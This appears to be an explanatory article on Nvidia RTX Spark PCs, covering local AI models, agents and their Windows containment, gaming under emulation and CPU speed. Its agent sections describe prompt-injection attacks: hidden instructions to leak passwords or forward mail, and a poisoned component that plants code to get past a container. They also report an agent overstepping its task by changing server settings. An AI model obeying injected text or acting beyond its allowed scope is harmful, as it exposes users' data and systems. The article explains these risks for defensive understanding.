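| Qwen3.6-35B | About 30GB | 17 of 30 | 95 | 24 s |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 17GB | 15 of 30 | 86 | 34 s |

The fastest models were the least reliable. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which explains its speed and probably some of its mistakes. Łysoń says comparing computers is similarly difficult because many factors matter. One computer may generate 40 tokens per second and another only 15, but the slower one may have enough memory for a larger model that solves a problem the smaller model cannot.

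The results also weaken the case for paying for 128GB. The model with the most correct answers fits in a 32GB laptop, while the largest model by file size came third and once took 27 minutes on a single attempt. However, six tasks are too few to rank the top three, and in Ivanov's first run, with one attempt per task, gpt-oss-120b had looked like the clear winner.

Another recent option is Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta for programming and agents. Quantized to 4 bits, it needs about 15 to 17GB of memory, so it should also fit in 32GB.

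*Open-Source Speed Demon* gives the larger models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Qwen3.5-122B scored 42, Nemotron 3 Super 36 and gpt-oss-120b 33. All three are older than Qwen3.8-27B, and models of a given size have improved quickly, so a model with more parameters is not necessarily better.

The gap between these local models and the best cloud models is harder to measure. Ivanov tested none of them, and Qwen scored 28 out of 30, so such short tasks could hardly show how much better a stronger model is. But the strongest open models are too large for these PCs. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the biggest in Nvidia's own family, has 550 billion parameters and would need 275GB of memory at 4 bits. Nvidia's September post also describes a local agent from Perplexity that can pass parts of a task to one of more than 15 cloud models when it needs "additional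 research or reasoning".

The cloud is also much faster with the same model. *Open-Source Speed Demon* puts Nemotron 3 Super at about 442 tokens per second in the cloud, compared with 14 to 18.5 on a DGX Spark. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 23 seconds in the cloud and 9 to 12 minutes on the DGX Spark.

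## How do AI agents run on these PCs, and what limits them?

An AI agent on an RTX Spark PC is a program that gets the next step from a language model, carries it out and sends back the result, repeating this until the task is complete. The model can run on the PC or in the cloud. On 7 October 2026, nine days before the first RTX Spark computers went on sale, Microsoft released software that can restrict which files and websites an agent can access. The software limits the damage an agent can do but does not stop it from attempting harmful actions. Both this software and the main agent programs also work on PCs without an RTX Spark chip.

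### One task from request to result

Portable Computer is an agent from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. Among the uses that NVIDIA suggests for it is finding avoidable fees in two years of brokerage summaries and tax returns. On an RTX Spark PC, this would work roughly as follows:

1. The user types the request. The agent program adds its own standing instructions and a list of tools that the model may ask for, such as one that lists the files in a folder and one that opens a PDF.
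2. The agent program passes this text to the inference software, which runs the model on the GPU.
3. The model writes a plan and asks for a tool, perhaps to list the files in the tax folder. It cannot open the folder itself, because a language model only produces text.
4. The agent program runs the tool. If the user or the developer has set a policy, Windows blocks anything the policy does not allow. Otherwise, the list of files goes back to the model as more text.
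5. The model asks for the first document, then the next. Steps 3 and 4 may repeat dozens of times.
6. If the local model needs help, Portable Computer asks the user for permission before it sends anything to a cloud model.
7. The model writes its answer, with the file and page for every figure.

Perplexity introduced Portable Computer in August 2026, at first only for Linux. The two other agents that Nvidia promotes most are OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. OpenClaw is an open-source project with more than 380,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hermes remembers information between sessions and saves procedures that worked as reusable "skills". All three agents rely on llama.cpp to run local models on Windows.

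Some programs offer no way for other software to control them. In June, NVIDIA described an agent developed by H Company that operates such programs by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard.

In September, Nvidia said that Portable Computer and OpenClaw's simplified local setup need at least 24GB of graphics memory. The cheapest RTX Spark laptops have 24GB of memory in total, and Windows needs part of it, so 32GB is a more realistic minimum for local agents.

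### What each safeguard does

An agent usually has the same rights on a PC as the person who started it, so it can delete any folder that person can delete. Microsoft's remedy is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), open-source software that runs an agent, or only the code it writes, inside a restricted environment.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main kinds of containment. Process isolation restricts the files and network connections of a single program. It adds little delay, which suits coding agents that run many short tests. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows session, with a separate desktop, clipboard and user account, so the agent can't read what the user copies or send fake keystrokes to the user's programs.

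The separate account also gives the agent its own identity, under which Windows records what it does. An administrator who discovers a missing file can then find out whether a person or an agent deleted it. For agents that run in the user's own session, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* offers the simpler method of tagging the processes they start. Both methods make mistakes easier to investigate but don't prevent them.

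Nvidia's OpenShell adds further controls and, on Windows, uses MXC underneath. According to Nvidia, it blocks every outgoing connection that the policy does not list. It also withholds the secret keys for online services from the agent and adds them to requests on the way out, so a hostile web page can't trick the agent into revealing them. Nvidia describes these protections mainly in terms of Linux features, so the Windows version may differ in detail.

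OpenShell can also control which model receives a query. In one setup NVIDIA describes, the policy blocks all outside model providers, so every query goes to the PC's own GPU. A looser policy could keep private queries on the PC and send the rest to the cloud. When it announced RTX Spark, NVIDIA promised that OpenShell would disguise personal information in the cloud queries. Such software typically replaces names and account numbers with placeholders. This works well for incidental details, like the name at the top of a letter, but helps much less with a tax return, because a cloud model cannot check the figures unless they are included in the query.

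Routing can save money as well as protect privacy. Delgado (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* that ServiceNow, a business software company, built its Arc desktop agent on OpenShell, and that Arc can start with a small, cheap model and move to a larger one when necessary. This can conflict with privacy, because if a confidential question is too hard for the local model, the user has to accept a worse answer or share the data.

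### An example of a policy

Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) gives an illustrative policy for an agent that builds a software project:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read the source folder | The agent can read the code but not change it |
| Read and write the output folder | The agent can save the finished program |
| No access to Documents or Desktop | The agent cannot open the personal files there |
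| No network access except to npm, a public code library | The agent can download components but cannot contact other sites |
| Stop after 30 seconds | A build that hangs does not run indefinitely |

Suppose one of the downloaded components contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's tax returns. The model may follow it, but the agent cannot open the Documents folder or connect to the attacker's server. The agent also cannot change the policy to give itself more access.

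The attacker can still get around the policy. The agent is allowed to write to the output folder, so a hidden instruction could make it add harmful code to the finished program. If the user later runs that program outside the container, none of these rules apply.

A good policy can also save the user time. Delgado describes a coding agent that can edit and test within one project without asking for approval at each step, but cannot access the rest of the computer. When an agent needs something outside its limits, it can explain which permission is missing and ask for it (Millward 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*).

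It is hard to know in advance what an agent will need. MXC has an audit mode that records everything the agent tries to use, and a developer can write the policy from that record. But this mode effectively turns off the containment, so Spcnet.it advises using it only with code the developer controls.

### What was ready at launch

Microsoft finished its basic containers in time for the launch, but several of the agents and management tools that it and Nvidia had promoted alongside them were still unfinished.

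| Software | Status | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| MXC process isolation | Released on 7 October | Windows 11; MXC also supports Linux and macOS |
| MXC session isolation | In test versions of Windows in June; among the Windows options by late October | Windows 11 |
| MXC with small virtual machines | Experimental in late October | Windows 11 and Linux |
| Central controls for IT departments | Promised "soon" in October | Windows 11 |
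| OpenShell | Supported MXC by launch | Windows and Linux |
| OpenClaw | Supported MXC by launch | Local setup on any Nvidia RTX GPU with 24GB |
| Hermes Agent | Local setup on Windows since September; MXC support still to come in October | Nvidia RTX and DGX computers |
| Portable Computer | OpenShell beta for Windows due in the first week of December | Nvidia RTX GPUs with 24GB |
| PAIR | Beta since September | Many Nvidia GPUs and recent Macs |

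In June, Nvidia said that the developers of Hermes Agent and OpenClaw were adopting the new protections. By 9 October, according to Millward, OpenClaw, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot supported MXC, but support for Hermes Agent, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude Code was still to come. Someone who bought an RTX Spark laptop on launch day could therefore run Hermes with a local model before it had the containment that Nvidia advertised.

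The unfinished controls matter mostly to companies. Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing office PCs, will let an IT department set MXC policies for all its computers. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, will help distinguish agents' actions from employees'. Nvidia's security design for companies, introduced in October, combines OpenShell with dedicated hardware (Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*).

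Nvidia calls RTX Spark computers the first Windows PCs "purpose-built for personal agents". The chip gives a laptop enough memory to run a large model alongside the agent. The security features mostly don't depend on the chip, since Microsoft requires only Windows 11 version 24H2 or later for process isolation.

### How agents go wrong

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A language model receives both the user's request and the text of a web page as tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should not. A page about hotels might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the user's saved passwords to the attacker's address.

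Containers stop such an attack only if it needs access that the policy doesn't allow. An agent that manages email has to read messages from strangers and send messages to other people, so a hostile message could get it to forward private correspondence using only the access its owner gave it. Microsoft says its Defender antivirus software protects against prompt injection in real time, which should catch some attacks. But a scanner is unlikely to catch them all, because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways.

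Excessive permissions make every other problem worse. Since December 2025, Windows 11 has required each agent to ask separately for permission before it opens six personal folders. But Mills (2026), in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*, notes that Windows treats the six folders as a single unit, so an agent that needs one file in one of them gets access to all six. MXC policies can grant much narrower access, but someone has to write them.

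An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent told to update a website decides that the quickest way is to change the server's settings, and breaks the site. A policy that lets the agent read the settings but not change them prevents this. The policy would not stop the agent from putting a wrong price on the website, because editing the website is its job.

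Mistakes like these are more serious when nobody is there to notice them. In *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Microsoft acknowledges that agents can run around the clock, "often without someone watching every step". An agent can ask for confirmation before a sensitive step such as a payment, but if it is working overnight, it then has to wait until morning. If it asks too often, its owner may start to approve requests without reading them.

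### Incidents and independent assessments

Millward cites "multiple publicly disclosed rogue agent hacks" as a reason for users to worry, but doesn't describe any of them. Microsoft (2026) had warned in May that employees were installing agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code on their own, and that many of these agents ran outside company controls while they changed code or opened confidential information. Microsoft responded by adding tools that find such agents on office PCs.

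OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft informally, and the project became a practical test of MXC, according to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*. In Nvidia's June announcement, Vincent Koc of the OpenClaw Foundation said the foundation strongly supported secure deployment on Windows. Huang went further at the October event, calling agents without MXC a "nonstarter", though Nvidia's September advertising for Hermes Agent, which did not yet support MXC, had emphasised one-click installation.

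Origin, an outside security company, reviewed MXC's published source code in June and found ten containment methods behind one set of policies. It said it was documenting how the isolation worked, "not whether it holds". Microsoft warned in the preview that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and called the default policies "overly permissive". The Windows version could not yet restrict an agent to particular internet addresses, so the npm exception in the example above would not have worked there.

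Microsoft has since declared MXC ready for general use. It is now a supported product, but that does not show that its containers can withstand a skilled attacker. On Windows, MXC uses ordinary process isolation by default, and its small virtual machines were still experimental in late October. Descriptions such as SC Media's "hypervisor-backed", which means that MXC relies on the technology that separates virtual machines, therefore make it sound stronger than it is. Microsoft recommends the virtual machines for riskier work because researchers have found that language models are getting better at escaping from containers. For now, it seems reasonable to trust MXC to prevent accidents and to be more careful with hostile material.

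### What local running improves

A local model keeps the text of a query on the PC, which is an advantage when the query contains tax records, medical letters or unpublished code. The rest of the agent may still use the internet. In another of Nvidia's examples for Portable Computer, the agent analyses a start-up's customer data on the PC, then posts the main findings to the team's Slack channel, which puts them on another company's servers.

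Microsoft is planning the same mix for Windows itself. In *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, Herrera (2026) reported that many agent tasks would run on the PC instead of in the cloud, and the Copilot assistant is due to divide its work between the two "in the coming months".

Local models also have no fee per token, which matters because agents use many tokens as each step adds tool results and documents to the text the model has to process. The saving depends on how busy the computer is. A $6,000 desktop running nonstop at 13 tokens per second would write about 1.2 billion tokens in three years, at a cost of roughly $5 per million before electricity. Handling eight requests at once would reduce this to about $1.60. Running the computer only a tenth of the time would make each token cost ten times as much.

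None of this affects the agent's judgement. A local model reads the same hostile web pages as a cloud model, and a small one may well be easier to mislead. Running the agent locally for privacy can even make it behave worse, since the most capable models run in the cloud.

### Sharing the work at home

Nvidia's Personal AI Router (PAIR) is a free, open-source program that lets an agent use several PCs in the same home. It finds compatible computers on the local network and sends each request to one with spare capacity. If someone starts a game on one PC, PAIR can move the AI work to another.

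In NVIDIA's "Sunday Reset" example, Hermes Agent sorts a crowded inbox into messages that need attention now, those that can wait and those to skip. Hermes divides the inbox among several subagents, and PAIR distributes their requests among the PCs.

PAIR helps only with requests that do not depend on each other, so a second PC does not speed up a task in which each step needs the result of the previous one. PAIR also cannot combine the memory of two PCs to run a larger model, whereas DGX Spark owners can do this by linking up to eight machines. Even for independent requests, two PCs may be less than twice as fast as one, because N1X is more efficient when it handles several requests together.

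The beta runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. It supports GeForce graphics cards from the RTX 20 series onwards, Nvidia's workstation cards of the same age, DGX Spark, and Macs with an M4 chip or newer. RTX Spark was not yet on sale in September and was not on that list, but Nvidia would have little reason to leave it out. PAIR still sends private text to other computers in the house, so the text is only as safe as the least secure of them.

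### The case for an always-on desktop

An agent stops when its laptop goes to sleep, so Nvidia promotes compact RTX Spark desktops for "always-on agents", which could watch an inbox or test code overnight. Desktops also benefit from a higher power limit. At the full 140 watts, the chip would use about 3.4 kilowatt-hours a day, though an agent that mostly waits for new email would need far less.

A separate desktop can also be safer. If its owner puts only the necessary files on it, the agent cannot damage or leak the owner's other files. This protection is weaker if the owner signs the agent in to the email and cloud storage accounts used on the main PC.

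Cloud agents can also run all day, without a new computer. Microsoft sells Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent its own Windows PC in a data centre. If an attacker takes over the agent, the company can delete that virtual PC and start again. A desktop at home is a better choice mainly for people who want to keep their data there or have enough work to keep it busy.

### How well do agents do in practice?

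Reviewers had little time to test AI agents on these PCs before the launch. In Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week*, Zac Bowden described on-device AI as "the big play" of the new platform. A week with a Surface Laptop Ultra is long enough to measure how fast a model runs, but too short to learn how often an agent deletes the wrong file or follows instructions in a hostile email.

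The speed tests allow a rough estimate of the wait. If a task takes 20 steps and the model writes 300 tokens in each, a computer that produces 13 tokens per second needs almost eight minutes, plus the time to read documents and run tools. That is slow for someone waiting at the keyboard but acceptable for an overnight job.

Reliability is a bigger concern for overnight jobs. In Ivanov's programming test on the related GB10 chip, the best local model succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, or 93%. If an agent had the same chance of success at each of ten steps and could not correct its errors, it would complete the whole task only about half the time:

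0.93^10 ≈ 0.5

Real agents can do better, because they can run a test, see that it failed and try again. This works only when the mistake is visible, such as when a program doesn't compile and produces an error message. An agent that sorts an important email into the "can wait" pile gets no error message, so it has no prompt to try again.

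## Which Windows programs and games run on it, and how well?

Most Windows programs run on N1X, either in a version made for Arm processors or through Prism, Microsoft's emulator. The main exceptions are programs that need a driver that exists only for Intel and AMD processors, including some online games whose anti-cheat software needs one.

On paper, the 20-core chip at its highest laptop power limit has about as much graphics power as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070 Laptop GPU, but emulation and slower memory reduce its performance. It can plausibly reach the 100 frames per second that Nvidia advertises, but in demanding games AI would have to generate many of those frames.

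### How Prism translates a program

A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for one type of processor. An x86 instruction is between 1 and 15 bytes long, while a 64-bit Arm instruction is always four bytes, so an Arm core cannot correctly decode an x86 program. Many x86 instructions also have no direct Arm equivalent. For example, an x86 processor can fetch a number from memory and add it to another in one instruction, which takes two on an Arm processor.

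Prism translates the program while it runs:

1. When the program reaches a block of instructions for the first time, Prism converts it into Arm instructions.
2. The CPU runs the converted block directly.
3. Prism keeps the block in memory. If the program repeats it a million times, Prism still converts it only once.
4. Windows also saves converted blocks on the drive, so that the program can reuse them the next time it starts.

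The translated program is usually slower than a native one, partly because it contains more instructions. x86 has stricter rules than Arm about the order in which one core's changes to memory reach the other cores, and the instructions Prism adds to preserve that order slow the program further. Windows lets users relax these rules for individual programs, which can make them faster but less stable.

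Saving the converted blocks doesn't remove the whole delay. *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (Barr, 2026) found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on any x86 computer, on later starts as well as the first. A likely reason is that the CPU still has to run the slower translated code while it unpacks the game's files.

Microsoft adapted Prism to this chip. Microsoft program manager Peter Dawoud said in Gizmodo's *Nvidia's RTX Spark Laptops Are the Kick in the Ass* that the company had also worked on "1% lows", the frame rate during the slowest 1% of frames. Players see low values as stutter, even when the average frame rate is high.

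### When emulation costs speed

Prism translates only CPU code. When an emulated game draws a picture, Nvidia's driver prepares GPU instructions much as it would on an Intel PC, and the GPU runs them at full speed.

The effect on a game therefore depends on which processor is slower. The CPU prepares the next frame while the GPU draws the current one, so the one that takes longer determines the frame rate. Suppose emulation makes the CPU's work take 30% longer:

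| | CPU time per frame | GPU time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| High settings, native | 8 ms | 14 ms | 71 |
| High settings, emulated | 10.4 ms | 14 ms | 71 |
| Low settings, native | 8 ms | 6 ms | 125 |
| Low settings, emulated | 10.4 ms | 6 ms | 96 |

Emulation doesn't lower the frame rate at high settings, because the CPU still finishes its work before the GPU. At low settings, the frame rate falls by 23%. Competitive players often lower the settings to raise the frame rate, so they are more likely to notice emulation than people who play slower games with every effect turned on.

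Many games rely heavily on one CPU core, and Chiappetta lists low single-thread scores among N1X's drawbacks. Mark Aevermann, Nvidia's marketing lead for RTX Spark, acknowledged in June that "RTX 5070-level" performance depended heavily on the application. PC Gamer's *Not just for AI agents* took this to mean that performance depends on how well a program runs under emulation.

### Why drivers and anti-cheat software are different

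Prism cannot translate drivers, because most of them run inside the kernel, the central part of Windows that controls memory and hardware. Prism runs outside the kernel, as part of an ordinary program. Windows on Arm accepts only kernel drivers made for Arm, so an old scanner or a VPN program with its own x86 driver won't work until the manufacturer releases an Arm version. Ordinary mice, keyboards and USB drives generally work because Windows supplies their drivers.

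Anti-cheat software often includes a kernel driver too. A cheat might read other players' positions from the game's memory so that its user can see them through walls. An ordinary program may not be able to detect a cheat that hides in the kernel, so the anti-cheat software installs a driver to look for it there. Tom's Hardware explains that emulated programs can't access such low-level parts of Windows, which also causes trouble for some copy protection.

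The anti-cheat developer therefore has to produce an Arm version. The game itself can still run through Prism, so a game with "native anti-cheat" is not necessarily native.

Nvidia told PC Gamer in June that it was working with developers to support Easy Anti-Cheat, BattlEye and Denuvo. OC3D's *Nvidia RTX Spark gains "native anti-cheat" support for Windows in many games* reported native support from the first two. In August, Nvidia added Javelin, which Electronic Arts uses, and gave the racing game *F1 25* as an example. According to TweakTown, *Battlefield 6* and *EA Sports FC 26* also need Javelin.

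These agreements only partly solved the problem. On 15 October, the day before the first computers went on sale, Chiappetta still listed "Some Anti-Cheat Incompatibility" among the drawbacks, without naming the systems. Some games may remain incompatible because an Arm version of an anti-cheat system works only in games whose publishers have added it. Nvidia did not mention Ricochet, the kernel-level system in *Call of Duty*, in its June statement to PC Gamer or its August post, so anyone who mainly plays that series has good reason to check before buying.

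### What runs natively and what needs Prism

Windows on Arm is several years older than N1X, and many common programs already had native Arm versions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* found that Windows on Arm worked better on that laptop "than ever before", and credited years of work by Microsoft and Qualcomm. Software companies, including Adobe, Blender and makers of anti-cheat software, have also made changes for the new chip, according to Windows Central's *I tested RTX Spark, and here's what I learned*.

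| Program or game | How it runs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Photoshop | Native | Since 2021 |
| Visual Studio, Microsoft's main programming tool | Native | Since November 2022 |
| Google Chrome | Native | Since March 2024 |
| SolidWorks, for engineering design | Prism | Shown in June 2026 |
| *Alan Wake 2* | Native | Shown in June 2026 |
| *Pragmata*, *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* | Prism | Shown in June 2026 |
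| *Fortnite*, *Valorant*, *League of Legends*, *PUBG* | Nvidia promised support | June 2026 |
| *F1 25*, *Apex Legends*, *Anno 117*, *ARC Raiders*, *The Finals* | Nvidia promised support | August 2026 |
| Programs that need an x86 kernel driver | Do not work | |

SolidWorks is an encouraging case because engineering programs are large and companies often depend on a particular one. In Gizmodo's demonstration, a reporter rotated and expanded a car model without any slowdown, but that is only a small part of what engineers do with the program. Add-ons and specialised devices can each need their own Arm driver.

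PC Gamer's *Developers are creating Arm game ports* describes three ways to support games on Arm: adapting an existing game to Arm, writing a fully native version, or leaving the game in x86 form and making it run better under Prism. The last is probably the least work for the developer. Nvidia promised in August that games from EA, Ubisoft and Embark would run "seamlessly", but it did not specify which approach each of them used.

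Krafton, Riot, NetEase and Microsoft's Xbox division had already announced support at the Computex fair. But Gizmodo pointed out in August that most of a typical player's library on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, would need emulation, and that Nvidia had not said how many games run natively. Publishers have little reason to rework ten-year-old games, but those games rarely need much computing power, so a loss of speed matters less.

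Native and emulated games can feel much the same. PC Gamer's *This is me playing Alan Wake 2's native Arm build* found little difference between that game and the emulated *Pragmata* and *Indiana Jones*. However, Nvidia chose the games and watched the reporter closely to keep the settings secret.

### How DLSS raises the frame rate

DLSS is Nvidia's name for a group of AI techniques that reduce the work of drawing a game. Two of them matter most for frame rates.

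Upscaling draws each frame at a lower resolution and uses AI to fill in the missing detail. On a 1440p screen (2,560 by 1,440 pixels), DLSS's Performance mode draws 1,280 by 720 pixels, a quarter of the total. Quality mode draws about 44% and usually looks better.

Frame generation inserts new frames between the ones that the game has drawn. The two techniques work together like this, with made-up frame rates:

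1. Without DLSS, the game runs at 30 frames per second at 1440p.
2. Performance mode raises this to 55. The gain is smaller than fourfold because some of the work doesn't depend on resolution, and upscaling takes time too.
3. Frame generation at 2x adds one new frame for each drawn frame. This also keeps the GPU busy, so the game now draws only 50 frames per second.
4. The screen shows 100 frames per second, 50 drawn and 50 generated.

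Frame generation makes movement look smoother but does not make controls respond any faster. The game still reacts to the mouse only in the drawn frames, which are 20 milliseconds apart. Frame generation also adds a short delay, because the software needs the next drawn frame before it can create the one in between. RTX Spark includes Nvidia's Reflex, which shortens other delays to compensate.

DLSS 4.5, the version in Nvidia's June demonstrations, supports frame generation at up to 6x. The same 100 frames per second can therefore describe very different experiences:

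| Frame generation | Drawn frames per second | Time between drawn frames |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 100 | 10 ms |
| 2x | 50 | 20 ms |
| 4x | 25 | 40 ms |
| 6x | 17 | 60 ms |

DLSS upscaling speeds up only the GPU, so the CPU may soon limit an emulated game. In the earlier example, upscaling that cut the GPU's time from 14 to 7 milliseconds would bring a native game to 125 frames per second but an emulated one to only 96. DLSS frame generation does not have this limit, because generating the extra frames runs almost none of the game's own code. It suits emulated games well, as long as they already draw enough frames to respond quickly.

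### Is 100 frames per second at 1440p realistic?

Nvidia promised 100 frames per second at 1440p in the latest games when it unveiled RTX Spark in June. Wccftech took this to be the frame rate without DLSS, and expected DLSS to raise it.

The first demonstrations did not support such a generous interpretation. Gizmodo saw *Pragmata* run smoothly at around 60 frames per second with upscaling on a pre-release Surface Laptop Ultra. Gizmodo does not mention frame generation for *Pragmata*, and says *Alan Wake 2* looked good without it. Nvidia kept the graphics settings secret, and very high settings could explain a low frame rate.

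Only the Surface had been usable at Computex, but by the Gamescom fair in August, Tom's Guide's *I tested 6 RTX Spark laptops for gaming* could report on playing games on all six. Nvidia was by then advertising "over 100 FPS".

The DGX Spark, which uses the closely related GB10 chip, allows a rough check of the claim. Its owners have to run Windows games under Linux, using one program to translate x86 instructions and another to imitate Windows. PC Gamer reported that a Reddit user with this setup got 44 frames per second in *Cyberpunk 2077*, a demanding game from 2020, at 1080p and medium settings.

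Tom's Hardware later added a much better result for the same game, over 175 frames per second at 1080p with high settings and "Ultra" ray tracing. That test used a different emulator, a newer compatibility program, and DLSS 4 with frame generation. DLSS 4 can generate at most three frames for each one the computer draws, so the computer itself drew at least 44 frames per second.

A 1440p screen has 1.78 times as many pixels as a 1080p one. If the frame rate fell in proportion, the result at 1440p would be:

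175 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 98 frames per second

This almost exactly matches Nvidia's number, but with 4x frame generation the chip would render only about 25 of those frames and generate the rest. That is too few rendered frames for a fast game to feel responsive. A laptop running at 80 watts would be slower still, displaying perhaps 80 frames per second. Lower graphics settings would help a lot, and light games such as *League of Legends* probably need no generated frames.

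The claim of 100 frames per second is believable if it includes DLSS and frame generation. A laptop is very unlikely to reach that rate in the most demanding new games drawn at full resolution.

### Compared with GeForce graphics

N1X has as many CUDA cores as the desktop RTX 5070. The laptop RTX 5070 has only 4,608, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX*, so "RTX 5070-level" performance is much easier to reach if it refers to the laptop chip.

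N1X cannot match the desktop RTX 5070 mainly because it has less power available. The RTX 5070 can draw 250 watts on its own, while N1X's CPU and GPU share 45 to 80 watts in a laptop. By the earlier estimate, N1X's GPU could sustain about 2.1GHz at best within that limit, compared with 2.5GHz for the RTX 5070. N1X also has less than half the card's memory bandwidth, and the card is usually paired with an Intel or AMD processor that runs games without emulation.

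Laptops with GeForce graphics are closer competitors. Nvidia's ratings for AI speed reflect both the number of cores and their clock speed, so they also give a rough idea of how much graphics arithmetic each chip can do. The N1X figures below are the earlier estimates for sustained speed, while the GeForce figures are Nvidia's maximums:

| GPU | CUDA cores | Trillion 4-bit operations per second |
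|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Laptop | 3,328 | 572 |
| RTX 5070 Laptop | 4,608 | 798 |
| RTX 5070 Ti Laptop | 5,888 | 992 |
| 20-core N1X, 45W | 6,144 | 680 |
| 20-core N1X, 80W | 6,144 | 830 |
| 18-core N1X, 45W | 5,120 | 570 |
| 18-core N1X, 80W | 5,120 | 690 |

At 80 watts, the 20-core chip is slightly faster than the RTX 5070 Laptop. At 45 watts, it falls about halfway between the RTX 5060 Laptop and the RTX 5070 Laptop, while the 18-core version matches the RTX 5060. Notebookcheck's prelaunch estimate for the 20-core chip was slightly higher, between the laptop versions of the RTX 5070 and 5070 Ti. Neither comparison accounts for emulation, so both are more useful for native games and games that use the GPU heavily.

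N1X does have one advantage here, which is more memory. Laptops with an RTX 5060 or 5070 typically have 8GB of graphics memory, and some new games need more than that for their most detailed textures. Even the cheapest RTX Spark laptop has 24GB to share between Windows and the game.

### Why the reviewers disagree

Reviewers in October disagreed about gaming, though several used the same machine. Tom's Hardware tested the most expensive Surface Laptop Ultra and concluded that gaming "isn't its strong suit", but called its gaming section "first impressions". Windows Central's *The Surface Laptop Ultra has an RTX Blackwell GPU* found that the laptop ran games smoothly but did not recommend it to PC gamers.

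Barr also tested the 20-core Surface with 128GB. It may have been Barr's favourite laptop of the year, despite the long loading times and "hiccups" from emulation. Its strengths included fast performance on battery power, when laptops with separate graphics chips often slow down. Chiappetta also praised the GPU. TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* was the most positive review, calling it "a great all-around package" for games, creative work and programming after more than a week of testing.

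These opinions conflict less than they seem to. A thin laptop that runs large AI models and also plays new games well is impressive. But the reviewers who complained about gaming are right for someone who only wants to play games, because that buyer can get a GeForce laptop for the same money and avoid both emulation and most anti-cheat problems.

Favourable reviews of the 20-core version may not apply to the slower 18-core one. Results may also vary with the power limit the manufacturer sets. Timm tested games on a different computer, the Asus ProArt P16, and included *NBA 2K27* with DLSS 5, a newer version of Nvidia's software.

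Some of the October complaints may be out of date. Amir (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra releases a patch*, reported on 2 November that Microsoft had released an update for reliability and performance problems reviewers had found. The update is for Microsoft's own laptop, so owners of other RTX Spark computers depend on their manufacturers and Nvidia's graphics drivers for similar fixes.

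## How fast is it in everyday and creative work, and how long does the battery last?

N1X is fast when a program can use all of its CPU cores, but on a single core, Apple's M5 chips are roughly 35 to 40% faster. RTX Spark laptops keep their speed when unplugged. A charge can last a working day of light use, but running the chip at full power can drain the battery in one to two hours.

### Single-core and multi-core speed

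A program can use several cores at once only if it can split its work into parts that do not depend on each other. A 3D renderer can do this because each core can calculate a different part of the picture. So can a compiler processing thousands of separate files. But when a laptop opens a program, runs the code on a web page or recalculates a chain of spreadsheet formulas, many steps need the result of the step before, so one core does most of the work while the others are mostly idle.

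Most programs do some of both. If a program can spread a share p of its work evenly over n equal cores, the most it can gain is:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

A program that can split 95% of its work across 20 cores runs about 10 times as fast as on one core, but one that can split only half runs 1.9 times as fast and would barely gain from another 20 cores. The speed of each core therefore matters much more for everyday work than the number of cores.

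### A prototype from the roadside

Some of the first detailed results came from Fouquin, a hobbyist and member of the TechPowerUp forum. TechSpot reported that Fouquin claims to have found a prototype Surface Laptop Ultra beside a road near Microsoft's headquarters in mid-June 2026. It had the 20-core chip and 24GB of memory. According to Notebookcheck, the prototype was labeled EV1.5 and Fouquin spent about a month with it.

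The prototype scored 540 points on one core and 5,771 on all cores in Cinebench 2026, which measures how fast a CPU renders a 3D scene. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX Spark Arm chip surfaces in first Cinebench 2026 leak* compared it with finished laptops:

| Laptop | Chip | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple MacBook Pro 16 | M5 Max | 736 | 9,270 |
| Asus Zenbook A16 | Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | 639 | 7,218 |
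| Surface Laptop Ultra prototype | 20-core N1X | 540 | 5,771 |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 14 | Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | 533 | 4,044 |
| Asus ProArt PX13 | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 468 | 6,945 |

On one core, the M5 Max was 36% faster than the N1X prototype, and the Snapdragon was 18% faster. Intel's chip matched the prototype, and AMD's was slower. On all cores, the prototype beat the Intel laptop by 43% but lost to the other three, and the M5 Max's lead grew to 61%. N1X's multi-core speed is therefore a strength only compared with some Windows laptops.

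The prototype was less than 11 times as fast with all 20 cores as with one, which is not surprising since half of them are small, slower cores.

The power settings make the multi-core score harder to interpret. The screenshot shows a sustained limit of 80 watts and a short-term limit of 95, but TweakTown reported that the chip drew only about 50 watts, in a hidden high-performance profile and with unfinished drivers. If the CPU could use the full 80 watts, the usual rule that power rises with the cube of clock speed would give it about 17% more speed and a score near 6,750, close to AMD's. But the CPU may already have been running at its top speed, in which case more power would not raise the score.

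### Why a single core is slower than Apple's

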